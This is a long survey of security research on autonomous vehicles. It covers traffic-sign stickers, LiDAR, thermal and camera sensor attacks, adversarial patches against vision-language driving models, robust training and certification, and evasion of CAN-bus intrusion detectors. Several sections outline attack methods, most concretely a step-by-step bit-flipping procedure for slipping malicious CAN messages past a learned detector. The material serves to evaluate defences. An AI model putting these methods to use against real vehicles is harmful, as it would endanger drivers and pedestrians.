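*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies stealthy appearing attacks, which make a car mistake an object for a traffic sign of the attacker's choice without people noticing anything odd. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind transfer too poorly to have much effect on commercial systems. In its evaluation, the leading earlier method, which uses an image generator to make natural-looking patterns, succeeded only 15.3% of the time.

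The 15.3% figure may not be reassuring. If it were the chance of the car storing the false sign at each moment, the chance of storing it at least once in ten independent moments would be about 81%.

Attacks that use stickers to turn one sign into another, as with the JRC's "Stop" sign that became "End-of-speed-limit", are harder to predict because the result depends on whether the car replaces a stored reading with a later one. If it doesn't, the attack has to work from far away, when the car first detects the sign. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question for later research.

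### Attacks on the sensors

Since 2025 several teams have tested attacks that corrupt what a sensor records, and some of these tests involved moving vehicles.

The most complete experiment is the LiDAR test in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks an approaching car and sends laser pulses into its LiDAR. Earlier teams had tested such attacks on targets that were stationary or moving at no more than about 5 km/h. This team drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR at up to 60 km/h along a private road, with a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

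At 60 km/h with one recent LiDAR, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the detection software found the pedestrian every time between 20 and 30 metres. The percentages are calculated over many frames, but those frames come from only four passes at each speed.

Some newer LiDARs check whether a returning pulse carries their own timing pattern. A modified attack still hid the pedestrian from one of these until the car was about 40 metres away. The attack's success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres, but this is a poor measure of the attack, because at that distance the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any interference.

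No automated system was driving in these high-speed tests. To test automated driving, Sato and colleagues used a small research vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist while travelling at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle detected obstacles with a conventional algorithm that groups nearby points, so this was a failure of sensing and not of a learned model. A better-trained neural network would not have helped if the points had already disappeared.

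Mirrors can mislead a LiDAR without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes controlled tests in which reflections created false obstacles or hid real ones. The researchers traced the effects through Autoware and reproduced them in CARLA, a driving simulator. A later version appears in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security symposium, and reports that the false obstacles triggered emergency braking.

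In a paper from the same programme, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues describe a film that bends light before it enters a sensor. The film shifts the field of view, so everything appears in the wrong direction. On a research vehicle, a 20-degree shift seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and the LiDAR's estimate of the car's own movement. The object detectors put objects in the wrong places, but their confidence scores barely fell, so a monitor that checked only those scores would probably miss the attack.

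Some companies add thermal cameras to help at night and in fog, but these cameras have their own weaknesses. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied three of them and found that heat sources could disrupt how they adjust contrast and recalibrate. On recorded scenes, this reduced a standard accuracy score for pedestrian detection by up to 50%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%. Some false obstacles appeared minutes after the heat source had gone. These are worst-case results from research detectors connected to the cameras, not from a carmaker's own system. Changes to the signal processing cut the 50% loss to 4%.

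Cars with two cameras side by side can judge distance by comparing the images, a method called stereo vision. Stripes and other repeated patterns make it hard to match a point in one image to the same point in the other. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They then projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a test site. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The university's announcement gives no success rates. It also notes that fences can cause the same error, so carmakers have a reason to fix it even if they expect no attacks.

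The evidence is weaker for an attack on high dynamic range (HDR) cameras. Many of these cameras merge several exposures taken in quick succession, which works badly if the light changes between them. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at eight cameras. Half of one smartphone's frames were extremely dark compared with frames taken under steady light, while some other cameras produced brighter images. Images from a camera without HDR also darkened in some tests, so the merging may not explain the whole effect.

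The vehicle test used OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, in a parked car with the light source three metres directly in front. A traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. OpenPilot's screen stopped showing a planned path, but the team couldn't tell why and does not claim that detection, planning or control had failed. In separate tests on the smartphone, the effect was strongest in darkness and much weaker in even dim lighting. It also shrank quickly with distance. A driver is much more likely to experience the attack as glare at close range than as a sudden blackout.

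| Study | Laboratory or simulation | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Research models | Four production cars with a driver, at 5 mph |
| Sato and colleagues | LiDAR sensors | A car at up to 60 km/h, and a self-driving research vehicle at up to 15 km/h |
| *Seeing is Deceiving* | CARLA simulator | A vehicle running Autoware |
| Calipari and colleagues | Simulation and sensors | A research vehicle |
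| Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Three thermal cameras and several models | Driving tests at up to 40 km/h |
| University of Florida | Sensors, algorithms, AI models and simulation | A vehicle at a test site |
| Domeke and colleagues | Cameras and simulation | A parked car |

Only Wang and colleagues tested carmakers' own recognition systems, and they measured what appeared on the dashboard. None of these studies shows a production car braking or steering wrongly because of an attack.

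### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems are built around vision-language models. One network turns the camera image into numbers, a connecting layer converts these into a form a large language model can use, and the language model describes the scene, chooses an action and gives a reason. Developers like these models because the models may cope better with unusual situations and people can read their explanations.

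Researchers have begun to attack models that accept both images and text in the same ways as older models. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a printable patch for this purpose. In a test on 100 images, the patch was meant to make a model report a speed-limit sign. It succeeded 35% of the time on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 30% for the best earlier method. With 100 images, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also asked models what the car should do next and report that the patch misled the answers. But a car would need several more steps to turn a text answer into steering, and GPT-4o was not designed to drive.

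*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that covers the whole surface of a vehicle with a pattern, rather than a small patch, so that it works from more angles. The attack targets the image network and the layer that connects it to the language model, so the attacker doesn't need to know what question or instruction the driving system gives the model. This removes one obstacle that might have made such systems harder to attack than ordinary sign recognisers.

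Two studies from 2026 examine how these attacks carry over to driving and to other models. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses black-box attacks with physically realistic patches to compare open-source systems that drive in a closed loop using only cameras. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch designed for one architecture also works on another. Both questions matter because the sign tests showed that an attack's success on one model can be weak evidence that it will work on a different car.

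No published test seems to have put such a patch in front of a production car that drives with a vision-language model, so the gap between laboratory and road results for these cars is not yet known. The model's written explanations are unlikely to give much protection, because if a patch has corrupted how the model interprets the scene, the model may output a sensible reason for stopping at a crossing that isn't there.

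### Does laboratory work overstate the danger?

If someone puts a published sticker design on a sign to hide it from cars, the average passing car is probably much less likely to miss the sign than the original papers suggest. In his abstract for USENIX's 2026 symposium, the security researcher Stefan Savage notes that researchers have taken over ordinary cars remotely several times, but there is little evidence of similar attacks outside research. André Weimerskirch, of the company Block Harbor Cybersecurity, says in another abstract that confirmed incidents are still mostly vehicle theft and engine tuning.

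But an average over cars and stickers is a poor measure of the risk from a deliberate attacker, who can choose both. Someone who wanted to fool C2 could rent one, try the six stickers in an afternoon and keep the two that worked. Other cars with the same recognition software would probably share the weakness. Published attacks hid a stop sign from C2 in six runs out of six, and the failure of 24 combinations on other functions doesn't reduce that risk for C2's owners.

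The stickers were also published between 2018 and 2022, before anyone had described sign memory, and none was an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about sign memory would try to strengthen a sticker at its weakest distance, even if this made it less effective on average. The low success rate on the other cars may therefore be due as much to the limits of these attacks as to the cars' resistance.

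Other kinds of attack have hardly been tested on production cars. Xia, Gao and Shi, also in the USENIX programme, tested one on detection models. It adds phantom objects to a camera image so that the detection software takes too long to process the image. The software still detects the real objects correctly, so an accuracy test might not reveal the problem even though the car reacts too late.

The lack of incidents is weak evidence too, because attackers' motives can change, and so can the skill and money they need. In an abstract, Savage seeks to explain the lack of incidents partly by what makes an attack attractive. Weimerskirch expects AI to reduce both the skill and the money needed.

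Manufacturers could answer much of this question, since they can test their own recognisers at normal speeds and with full knowledge of the design, but they have said very little in public. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four cars and agreed not to identify the models. The Florida researchers alerted some makers of thermal cameras. According to *Study*, a heise online news report on their work, the researchers don't expect to hear whether the companies change anything.

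This secrecy protects the companies from embarrassment and perhaps delays copycats, but it keeps useful information from drivers. Wang and colleagues name five models from 2023 and 2024, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't say which four they tested, so owners can't learn from the paper whether theirs is the car that missed the stop sign.

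## How much protection do robust training and mathematical proofs give?

If a vehicle's sign-recognition model misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, the manufacturer has two main ways to strengthen the model. It can train the model on attacks, which usually helps but does not guarantee protection. It can also look for a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind will work. So far, such proofs cover only small changes, small stickers or small networks.

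### Training a model on its own worst cases

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2018, as a problem with two opposing goals:

*min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]*

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *ℓ* is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and *E* is the average over the training images. The inner part is the attacker's goal, which is to find the change *δ* within the budget *ε* that does the most damage. The outer part is the developer's goal, which is to choose parameters that keep even this damage low. In practice the training program alternates between the two:

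1. It takes a batch of labelled images and gives each a small random change.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. It trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats the second step, often about ten times.
4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
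5. It moves on to the next batch and builds new attacks, because the old ones were designed for a model that has since changed.

Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much computing as usual. Object detectors need even more. An attacker can put a patch almost anywhere in a street scene, and *IPG* (2025), a study of patch training, calls it impractical to generate a new patch at every training step.

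Step 3 is also why the method gives no guarantee. The program searches for the worst change but may not find it, so a better search could still defeat the finished model.

Adversarial training also protects a model mainly against the attacks it has seen. *AdROD* (2026) compared two adversarially trained detectors on digitally altered driving scenes. Both had trained on solid patches, but the test used a semi-transparent pattern over entire stop signs. The detector trained on stop signs did noticeably better than the one trained on people, but both were less robust than when training and test conditions matched. A manufacturer that trains a detector against existing stickers should therefore expect less protection against new designs.

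### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust models tend to make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where a figure was available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On that benchmark, the robust models labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly, and 47% under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

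These comparisons of published models are not controlled experiments, so differences in training data and methods account for part of the gap. Two robust models did slightly better than their ordinary counterparts. None of the benchmarks contains traffic scenes.

The loss of accuracy matters in a car because ordinary mistakes occur on every journey, even if the car is never attacked. If robust training cut a sign recogniser's accuracy on unaltered signs from 99% to 95%, the recogniser would misread five times as many of them.

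Better training methods can reduce how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) deals with models that work out where a camera is by matching its image to known places. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had cut ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points on one model and 6.9 on another, while the new method had cut it by 2.2 and 1.4. The new method later reached 47% and 55% accuracy under attack, with a loss of less than five points in ordinary accuracy. Plain adversarial training eventually did better under attack, but by then it had lost 13 points or more.

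### Defences that failed a second test

Many other defences scored well in their designers' tests but later failed. A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that the attacker's search follows. Suppose a recogniser rounds every pixel value before it examines the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search stalls. The model therefore scores very well, even though it may be as easy to fool as before.

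In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. When a defence included a step such as rounding, they kept the step in the forward pass but calculated the gradient as if it were absent. When a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Madry's adversarial training did not rely on gradient masking and resisted their attacks much better.

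The designers of later defences knew about this and tried adaptive attacks of their own. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen of these defences and broke them all. They had chosen the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result doesn't measure how often defences fail in general, but it does show that designers often test their own defences with attacks that are too weak. The team also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, because each defence needs its own.

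Some recent defences use an image generator to clean the picture before the model processes it. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review and testing tool, that their apparent robustness also collapsed in 2025, when other researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

A credible evaluation now has to meet several conditions:

- The testers state the permitted changes and what the attacker knows, then attack the complete system, including any filter in front of the model, with an attack designed for it.
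- They run a standard set of strong attacks as a minimum. The best known is AutoAttack, a set of four that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. They retested more than 50 defended models and got lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points.
- If the defence uses randomness, they repeat the attack over many draws. Talluri suggests at least 50.
- They report the worst result over several kinds of change as well as the average. In one benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.
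- They check the attack itself, for instance by confirming that larger changes fool the model more often.

The stickers tested on production cars would not meet the first condition, since none was designed to overcome the cars' memory for signs.

Talluri's tool automates part of this work. It contains more than 50 attacks and screens models with a quick measure about 30 times faster than running a standard attack. It also warns of gradient masking, and 92% of its warnings were correct, though that figure doesn't measure how many cases it missed. The quick measure comes from a study that tested only one family of networks. A carmaker could usefully run such a tool after every retraining to catch a sudden loss of robustness, but a good result would show only that a known list of attacks had failed.

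AI agents may eventually design adaptive attacks too. In a 2025 study that Talluri cites, language-model agents broke as many as 75% of defences written as exercises but at most 21% of those in real research code. Models have improved a lot since then, so attackers can probably automate more now.

### A guarantee built from noise

Certified defences avoid this contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no permitted change can alter the output. One such defence, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier, and Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a precise guarantee for it in 2019. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common label.

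Suppose the leading label, A, appears with probability at least *pA*, and every other label with probability at most *pB*. An attacker then changes the image by *δ*. The size of the change is its *L₂* norm, *‖δ‖₂*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If *δ* is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap, so the probabilities can't change much. The proof makes this exact:

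1. Let *Φ(z)* be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and *Φ⁻¹* its inverse. In the worst case for the defender, the copies labelled A are exactly those whose noise along the direction of *δ* is less than *Φ⁻¹(pA)* standard deviations.
2. The attack moves every copy by *‖δ‖₂/σ* standard deviations in that direction. The probability of A can therefore fall no lower than *Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)*.
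3. By the same reasoning, the probability of any other label can rise no higher than *Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)*.
4. A stays in the lead as long as the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for its rivals. Solving for *‖δ‖₂* gives the largest change that cannot alter the label.

The result is the certified radius:

*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))*

For example, suppose a 32×32 colour image has values from 0 to 1, and *σ* = 0.25, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1. Since *Φ⁻¹(0.9)* is about 1.28 and *Φ⁻¹(0.1)* about −1.28, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. No change smaller than that can alter the label.

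The image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A sticker that changes 5% of them, about 154, by 0.5 each has a size of √(154 × 0.25), or about 6.2, which is 19 times the certified radius. To stay within the radius, the sticker could change those values by only about 0.026 each, or roughly 7 of 255 brightness levels, which would make it almost invisible.

With the same probabilities, reaching a radius of 6.2 by adding noise would require a *σ* of about 4.8, nearly five times the whole range from black to white, and no sign would be recognisable. A higher *pA* would not increase the radius enough either, because the developer has to estimate *pA* by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the radius at *σ* = 0.25 would be only about 0.95, with 99.9% confidence.

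The proof is valid, but it covers only faint changes spread across an image, which an attacker might make by tampering with the data between the camera and the model. It does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

### Certificates against stickers

A certificate against patches must hold for any change within a limited area. The leading method, PatchCleanser (2022), covers parts of the image with blank masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to German traffic signs, using 36 overlapping mask positions. At least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

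Before any attack, the developer runs the recogniser on the clean image with every single mask and every pair of masks, a total of 666 combinations. If the label is correct every time, the image is certified. If an attacker later adds a patch, one of the masks will cover it and leave only clean pixels, so the recogniser will give the correct label whichever second mask is added. A wrong label will not survive every second mask, because one of them will cover the patch and restore the correct label. The system can therefore identify the correct label without knowing where the patch is.

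This almost never worked on traffic signs with an ordinary recogniser. The certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies, was 4.8%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same once a mask hides the digits. On a smaller network, a single mask over the centre caused errors in at least half the images, and the system certified none of the 651 speed-limit images.

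Saxena and colleagues then trained the recogniser on masked signs, with extra masks over the centre, so it learned to use whatever remained visible. This raised certified accuracy to 60.0% against one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. If the image showed an area 75 centimetres across, such a patch would be about 12 centimetres wide. The defended system's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

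They also attacked the system with digital patches, and it labelled 85.7% of the 2,000 images correctly. These patches targeted the recogniser without its defence, so an adaptive attack might have lowered accuracy further, but no patch of this size could have lowered it below 60.0% on these images.

The team trained each version only once and gives no running times in seconds. In use, the network must run between 36 and 666 times per image, which could mean almost 20,000 runs a second for one sign at 30 frames a second. *CertMask* (2025) describes a certificate that needs less computation, because the number of runs grows linearly with the number of masks rather than with the number of mask pairs.

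Developers issue this kind of certificate for clean test images, but a car on the road may only ever encounter the sign with the sticker on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify an image in which a patch has already fooled the model. The model mislabels the unmasked image but labels it correctly when the patch is covered, so the labels disagree and the check fails.

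Their own method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these images. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches covering about 0.5% of the image. Of the attacked images that fooled the underlying model, their method still correctly labelled and certified 35.1%, compared with none for the earlier method. The share was 24.8% for patches four times as large. Certifying the whole validation set of 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 34 metres.

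Even then, the certificate shows only that a patch has not changed the label. If the model would misread the clean sign, the system may certify the wrong label.

Some methods offer a weaker guarantee so that more can be proved. Certified recovery returns the correct label, while certified detection only warns that a patch may be present. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that certified detection methods often need a fallback. A car would therefore need a safe action to take at each warning.

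Certificates for object detectors are harder to obtain because a patch can hide an object completely. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs the detector on masked copies of a scene and proves, for some objects, that at least one good detection will survive. *AdROD* notes that this method is less effective when the patch overlaps the object, as a sticker on a stop sign does. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) adds that certified defences depend on a patch size and number fixed in advance. An attacker can use a larger sticker or an extra one.

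### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification examines the network's arithmetic. The developer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them. A program then calculates the range of values that each layer can produce, from the input through to the output. For example, if a neuron calculates *2a − b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the correct label has the highest score throughout the final range, the property holds.

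The ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the layers, so the program often has to split the problem into smaller cases. It either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition between verification tools. The competition included 45 properties of three traffic-sign networks, which classified between 82% and 96% of ordinary German signs correctly. Each property stated that a limited change to the pixels would not alter the label. The best tool disproved 36 of them, 34 within six seconds, and proved none. The other nine remained unsolved after up to eight minutes each.

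The results for object detectors were better. The best tool proved 66 of 72 properties of a small version of YOLO, a widely used detector. Each property was that the network would still find the object after a limited change to the image. The test's developers had made it easier by training the network adversarially, replacing its main part with a much smaller one and using images of only 52×52 pixels. In another test, with a YOLO detector and a Chinese traffic-sign dataset, four tools settled all 39 properties, proving 11 and disproving 28. The organisers had not yet received a description of that test, so it is unclear how large the permitted changes were.

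Proofs are possible even for some large networks. The winning tool also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allowed only one pixel to change and three of the proofs took more than 17 minutes each.

Larger changes are a more serious obstacle. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tested two small networks that detect objects and choose an action from dashcam images. It could prove robustness in 97% of cases for the smallest of five changes, and in 93%, 83%, 6% and 0% as the changes grew. The calculated ranges may simply have become too wide for a proof, so 0% does not mean that an attack exists for every image.

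The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. In the competition, the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Anyone relying on a proof should have a second tool check it.

### Choosing the right set of changes

Most proofs allow every pixel to change independently by a small amount, because this is easy to calculate with. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that real conditions don't change images this way. If the permitted change were large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one, it would also allow countless images that no camera could record.

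They instead took pairs of images from the CARLA simulator, one in clear weather and one in fog, from the same position. They then let a single number, *s*, blend the two:

*x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear)*, with *s* between 0 and 1

The verification program had to check every value of one number instead of the values of thousands of independent pixels. For small networks that only steer, this took a few minutes on one graphics processor for each combination of network, road and condition.

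The method exposed failures that a check only at full strength would have missed. For example, fog at full strength changed the steering of a network trained only in clear weather by 69% of the tolerance, a shift small enough to pass. Fog at 41% strength changed it by 101% of the tolerance. In simulated driving, the car did leave its lane in fog.

Another network, trained in mixed weather, drove safely in fog and at night but could not be certified. The proof allowed for fog that varied in strength along the road, which none of the simulated drives included. The tolerance also depended on an assumed reaction time that the team had fitted to its own highway tests.

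This study dealt with weather rather than attacks, but its approach could also suit stickers. A developer could describe a sticker by its position, size and colours instead of allowing every pixel to change. The set of allowed changes would then be closer to what an attacker can do, although describing a sticker with a free pattern takes many more numbers than describing fog.

| Study | What the proof covers | Permitted change | Result | Time |
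|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Images of German traffic signs | One square patch, 2.4% of the image | 60.0% certified accuracy | 666 network runs per image |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unattacked everyday photographs | One square patch, 0.5% or 2% of the image | 57.8% or 39.5% certified accuracy | About 2.4 seconds per image |
| Ladner and colleagues | Three traffic-sign networks | Limited change to the pixels | 0 of 45 properties proved, 36 disproved | Up to 8 minutes per property |
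| Ladner and colleagues | A small YOLO detector | Limited change to the pixels | 66 of 72 properties proved | 6 hours at most for all 72 |
| Ghalan and colleagues | Small steering networks in simulation | Any strength of fog, night or low sun | 5 of 12 cases certified | Minutes per case |

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It can help a carmaker and an assessor agree on how to state a property and document its proof, but it doesn't set a level of robustness that a car must reach.

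### What a robustness score can support

A robustness score is most useful for comparison. A carmaker can use it to choose between two recognisers, or to check that a retrained one is no weaker than the previous version, provided the testers use the same images, permitted changes and effort. A supplier contract could ask for both adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy, which put an upper and a lower limit, respectively, on worst-case performance.

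Such a score is still far from supporting a claim about a car. The testable claim suggested earlier covered any sticker smaller than a tenth of a stop sign. The best traffic-sign certificate covers a patch about a quarter of that size, on 60% of the test images. It also assumes that the car has already found the sign and cropped the image around it. The stickers that worked on a production car hid the sign from the car, possibly by defeating that step.

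The protection a certificate for single images gives also depends on the attack. In a car that remembers signs, one certified frame may be enough to defeat a hiding attack. The certificate does little against an appearing attack, because a certificate issued for images of real signs doesn't cover a false sign on a blank wall. It also doesn't help against attacks on the sensors.

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) considered formal safety proofs for complete driving systems not yet feasible. The recent proofs for small steering networks do not change that judgement. Ullrich and colleagues also note that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which invalidates earlier proofs. A manufacturer that retrains its recogniser to resist a new sticker therefore has to repeat the proofs before relying on them again.

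## Can an in-vehicle intrusion detector be made robust by design?

Most work on robust training and robustness proofs deals with images. The intrusion detection system (IDS) on a car's CAN bus reads much smaller inputs, about ten numbers per message, so an attacker has less to alter. Several teams have still defeated learned detectors in laboratory tests since 2023. One of these teams has also proposed a defence by design, in which the detector's settings are chosen to make an attack take longer.

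### What the detector reads

A CAN message, or frame, carries an identifier, a length code and up to eight bytes of data. The identifier indicates the content, such as engine speed, and sets the priority, with lower numbers going first. Every control unit on the bus receives every message, and the network has no built-in way to check who sent it. An attacker who controls one unit can therefore imitate another, or flood the bus with top-priority messages so that nothing else gets through.

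A learned detector treats each frame as a short list of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* (Aloraini, Javed and Rana, 2024) uses ten: the identifier, the length and the eight data bytes. The detector learns from labelled messages recorded during normal driving and staged attacks. Training does not require knowing what the bytes mean, which is useful because carmakers keep that secret.

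Many detectors use decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the third byte is above 127, and then assigns a label. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their outputs. Gradient boosting adds trees in rounds, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and XGBoost is a popular version. Other detectors use neural networks. Some of these predict the next message from a sequence of earlier ones and raise an alarm if the real message differs too much from the prediction.

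Even a detector with good test scores can be hard to use. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) reports that a random forest wrongly flagged 951 of 450,554 normal messages, or 0.2%. At that rate, a bus carrying 1,000 messages a second would produce about two false alarms every second. A car has no security analyst on board to review them, and an automatic response to each one could shut down working systems.

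### Disguising a message

An attacker can evade the detector by changing some of the numbers in a harmful message until the detector classifies it as normal. The attacker can also make harmless messages look malicious, so that the driver stops trusting the alarms or the car reacts to an attack that isn't happening.

In 2023 Longari, Noseda and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks*, worked out a method that alters messages one at a time as the attack proceeds. They used recordings from an Alfa Romeo Giulia Veloce. The attacker first trains a private detector, the "oracle", to imitate the one in the car. The attack then works as follows:

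1. The program makes many copies of the harmful message's data, each with a different bit flipped.
2. The oracle gives every copy an anomaly score.
3. If the lowest score is below the alarm threshold, the attacker sends that copy.
4. Otherwise the program flips another bit in the best copy, and continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

The method flips as few bits as possible to try to preserve the message's harmful effect. It must also account for the messages the attacker has already sent, because many of the target detectors examine a sliding window of recent messages.

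### What the attacks achieved

Three earlier studies reported large losses in detector performance. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (*On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, 2023) attacked four detectors with altered messages from a 2010 Hyundai Sonata. They designed every altered message to fool one of the detectors, a neural network, and then tried the same messages on the other three. Three of the four detectors did worse. A later summary in *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at about 40%.

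The exception was a neural network that examined sequences of messages. It still recognised the attack after a single message was changed, because the pattern across several messages remained intact. However, it was noticeably worse than the other detectors at detecting some unaltered attacks, and nobody in the study designed an attack specifically for it. The result is a good reason to study sequence-based detectors further, but it does not show that they resist an adaptive attacker.

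Aloraini and colleagues assumed that the attacker could record normal traffic through the car's diagnostic port but could not see the detector's answers. The attacker adds some malicious messages to the recording, trains a substitute detector and designs altered messages against it. The researchers measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm):

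*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A simple neural network's score fell from 95% to 38%, and the score of MTH-IDS, a more elaborate published detector, fell from 97% to 79%. The normal traffic available to the attacker came from the same public dataset as the detectors' training data, so the substitute may have been a closer match than a real attacker could build.

In the third study, from 2024, Barletta's group attacked four tree-based detectors directly, using only their outputs in response to queries. A weighted measure of accuracy fell by about 70%. In 2026 Barletta, Caivano and Catalano reported a similar loss from two other black-box attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, which require only the detector's final label. These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different cars, detectors and measures.

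More recent results are less uniform. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested published detectors on two public datasets and found that an attack's success depended on the detector, the quality of the dataset and how much the attacker knew.

Hossain and Moriano used recordings of a real car on a dynamometer, whose rollers let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. They allowed each data byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, to change by at most 5. As in Zenden's study, they designed the changes for a neural network and reused them on tree-based detectors. The table gives the share of malicious messages that each detector missed in an attack that switches on the reversing lights.

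| Detector | Unaltered messages | Changes that only follow the gradient | The same with a random starting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 1.8% | 1.8% | 95.0% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 1.7% | 92.7% |
| Extra trees, a more random kind of forest | 1.8% | 1.8% | 50.3% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 2.1% | 93.4% |
| Neural network | 11.0% | 11.0% | 45.5% |

The middle column is probably weak evidence of robustness. Following the gradient had no effect even on the neural network that supplied it, which suggests gradient masking or some other failure of the attack. Most of the damage appeared only when the attack began with a random change to the bytes. The trees may have memorised narrow ranges of byte values, in which case random changes alone might have caused almost as many errors. A test using only random changes would check this.

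Hossain and Moriano recommend extra trees as the most robust choice overall and describe its miss rate as generally below 60%. But in an attack that switches the reversing lights off, extra trees and the random forest each missed 99.7% of the altered messages. Both had already missed more than 40% of the unaltered ones. The neural network's worst result was a miss rate of 100% for false engine temperatures, but this is based on only six altered messages, and the network had failed to detect messages of this kind even before they were altered.

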